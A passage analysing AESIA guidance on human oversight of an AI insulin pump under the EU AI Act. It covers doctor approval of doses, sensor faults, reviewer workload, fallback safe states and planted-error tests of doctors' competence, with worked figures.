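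AESIA calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop", in which a person approves each action before it happens. It recommends this for high-risk uses even when there are many actions. It is less keen on "human-on-the-loop", in which the system acts first and a person can intervene afterwards. That preference makes sense for insulin because nobody can take back a dose once it is in the body. But having many actions to approve also makes approval unreliable, so the provider has to show that the doctor can keep up.

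In AESIA's pump example, the hazard is that a physical fault in the device produces false blood values and the AI proposes the wrong dose. The proposed control is for a doctor to check the dose against the blood values, but those values come from the same faulty device. If the true blood sugar is low and the device reports it as high, the AI will propose a large dose that looks right to the doctor. In much the same way, the faulty pressure sensor in the chemical plant kept its own alarm from sounding.

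For this fault, the provider may not count the doctor as a risk control unless the doctor has a source of information independent of the pump's sensor, such as a finger-prick test. The patient would have to do the test and report the result, and the provider would have to prove that response too. A second sensor that stops the AI when the two readings disagree would be a better control, and under Article 9 the provider should consider it first. The doctor can still help with other faults, such as when the AI calculates an excessive dose from a correct blood reading.

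The pump waits for the doctor's approval, so a slow response does not cause an overdose, but it does delay the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar may rise too far. The provider therefore has to compare the time needed for approval with the longest safe delay.

Suppose one doctor supervises 100 patients, and 40 of them need a breakfast dose, at times spread evenly between 7 and 8 o'clock. If each check takes 2 minutes, the doctor has 80 minutes of work in an hour. The last patient waits more than 20 minutes for an answer, and the doctor is under pressure to approve doses without checking them properly. The provider could limit the number of patients per doctor or let the pump give small, routine doses within a range that the doctor has approved in advance.

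Pressing the stop button on a factory robot usually makes it safer, but stopping an insulin pump can leave a patient who depends on it dangerously ill within hours. For the pump, the safe state that Article 14 requires might be a fixed, low rate of delivery that the doctor has set for that patient. The pump should switch to this rate automatically if the doctor doesn't answer, for instance at 3 in the morning.

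**Competence.** AESIA recommends training followed by an assessment, and a "forced error" mode in which the system proposes wrong doses to test whether doctors notice. This comes close to measuring a detection rate. In AESIA's example, the wrong dose comes with abnormal blood values, which give the doctor a clue. The provider should also plant errors that look plausible, because doctors are most likely to miss those.

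AESIA would keep the forced errors out of live use, where they could cause real harm, but doctors in a test expect to find mistakes. A safer way to test them during ordinary work would be to add fictional patients to their queues, with no pump connected. The hospital would have to make sure these cases do not delay the real ones.

How many errors doctors must catch depends on what the rest of the design does. Suppose 1,000 patients receive four dose proposals a day, or 1.46 million a year, and one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous. That makes 146 dangerous proposals a year. If the provider considers one dangerous dose a year acceptable, the doctors' task looks like this:

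| | Dangerous proposals reaching doctors per year | Share doctors must catch | Planted errors needed, with no misses, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the dose | 146 | 99.3% | 436 |
| A built-in limit blocks 95% of them | 7.3 | 86% | 21 |

With the limit, a hospital trial could realistically support the claim about doctors. The 21 planted errors should be ones that the limit would let through, since doctors will find an absurdly large dose easier to spot. The provider should also spread the errors over many doctors. With 21 doctors and one error each, the trial would take very little of anyone's time.

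The provider also has to ensure that hospitals use the pump as its safety case assumes. In AESIA's guide, the deployer decides how much autonomy the system has. If a busy hospital switched from having a doctor approve doses in advance to having a doctor review them afterwards, the doctor would no longer prevent any wrong dose, and all 7.3 dangerous proposals a year could reach patients. The provider should either remove the option to switch or justify the residual risk without relying on the doctor.

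The example also relies on the patient to refill the pump with the approved amount, although AESIA does not present this as a control. A patient who misreads 4 units as 14 can undo a correct decision by the AI and the doctor. Article 26 gives the patient no duties, because someone who uses a system privately is not a deployer. The provider could have the pump measure out the approved dose itself, so that the dose no longer depends on the patient reading the number correctly.
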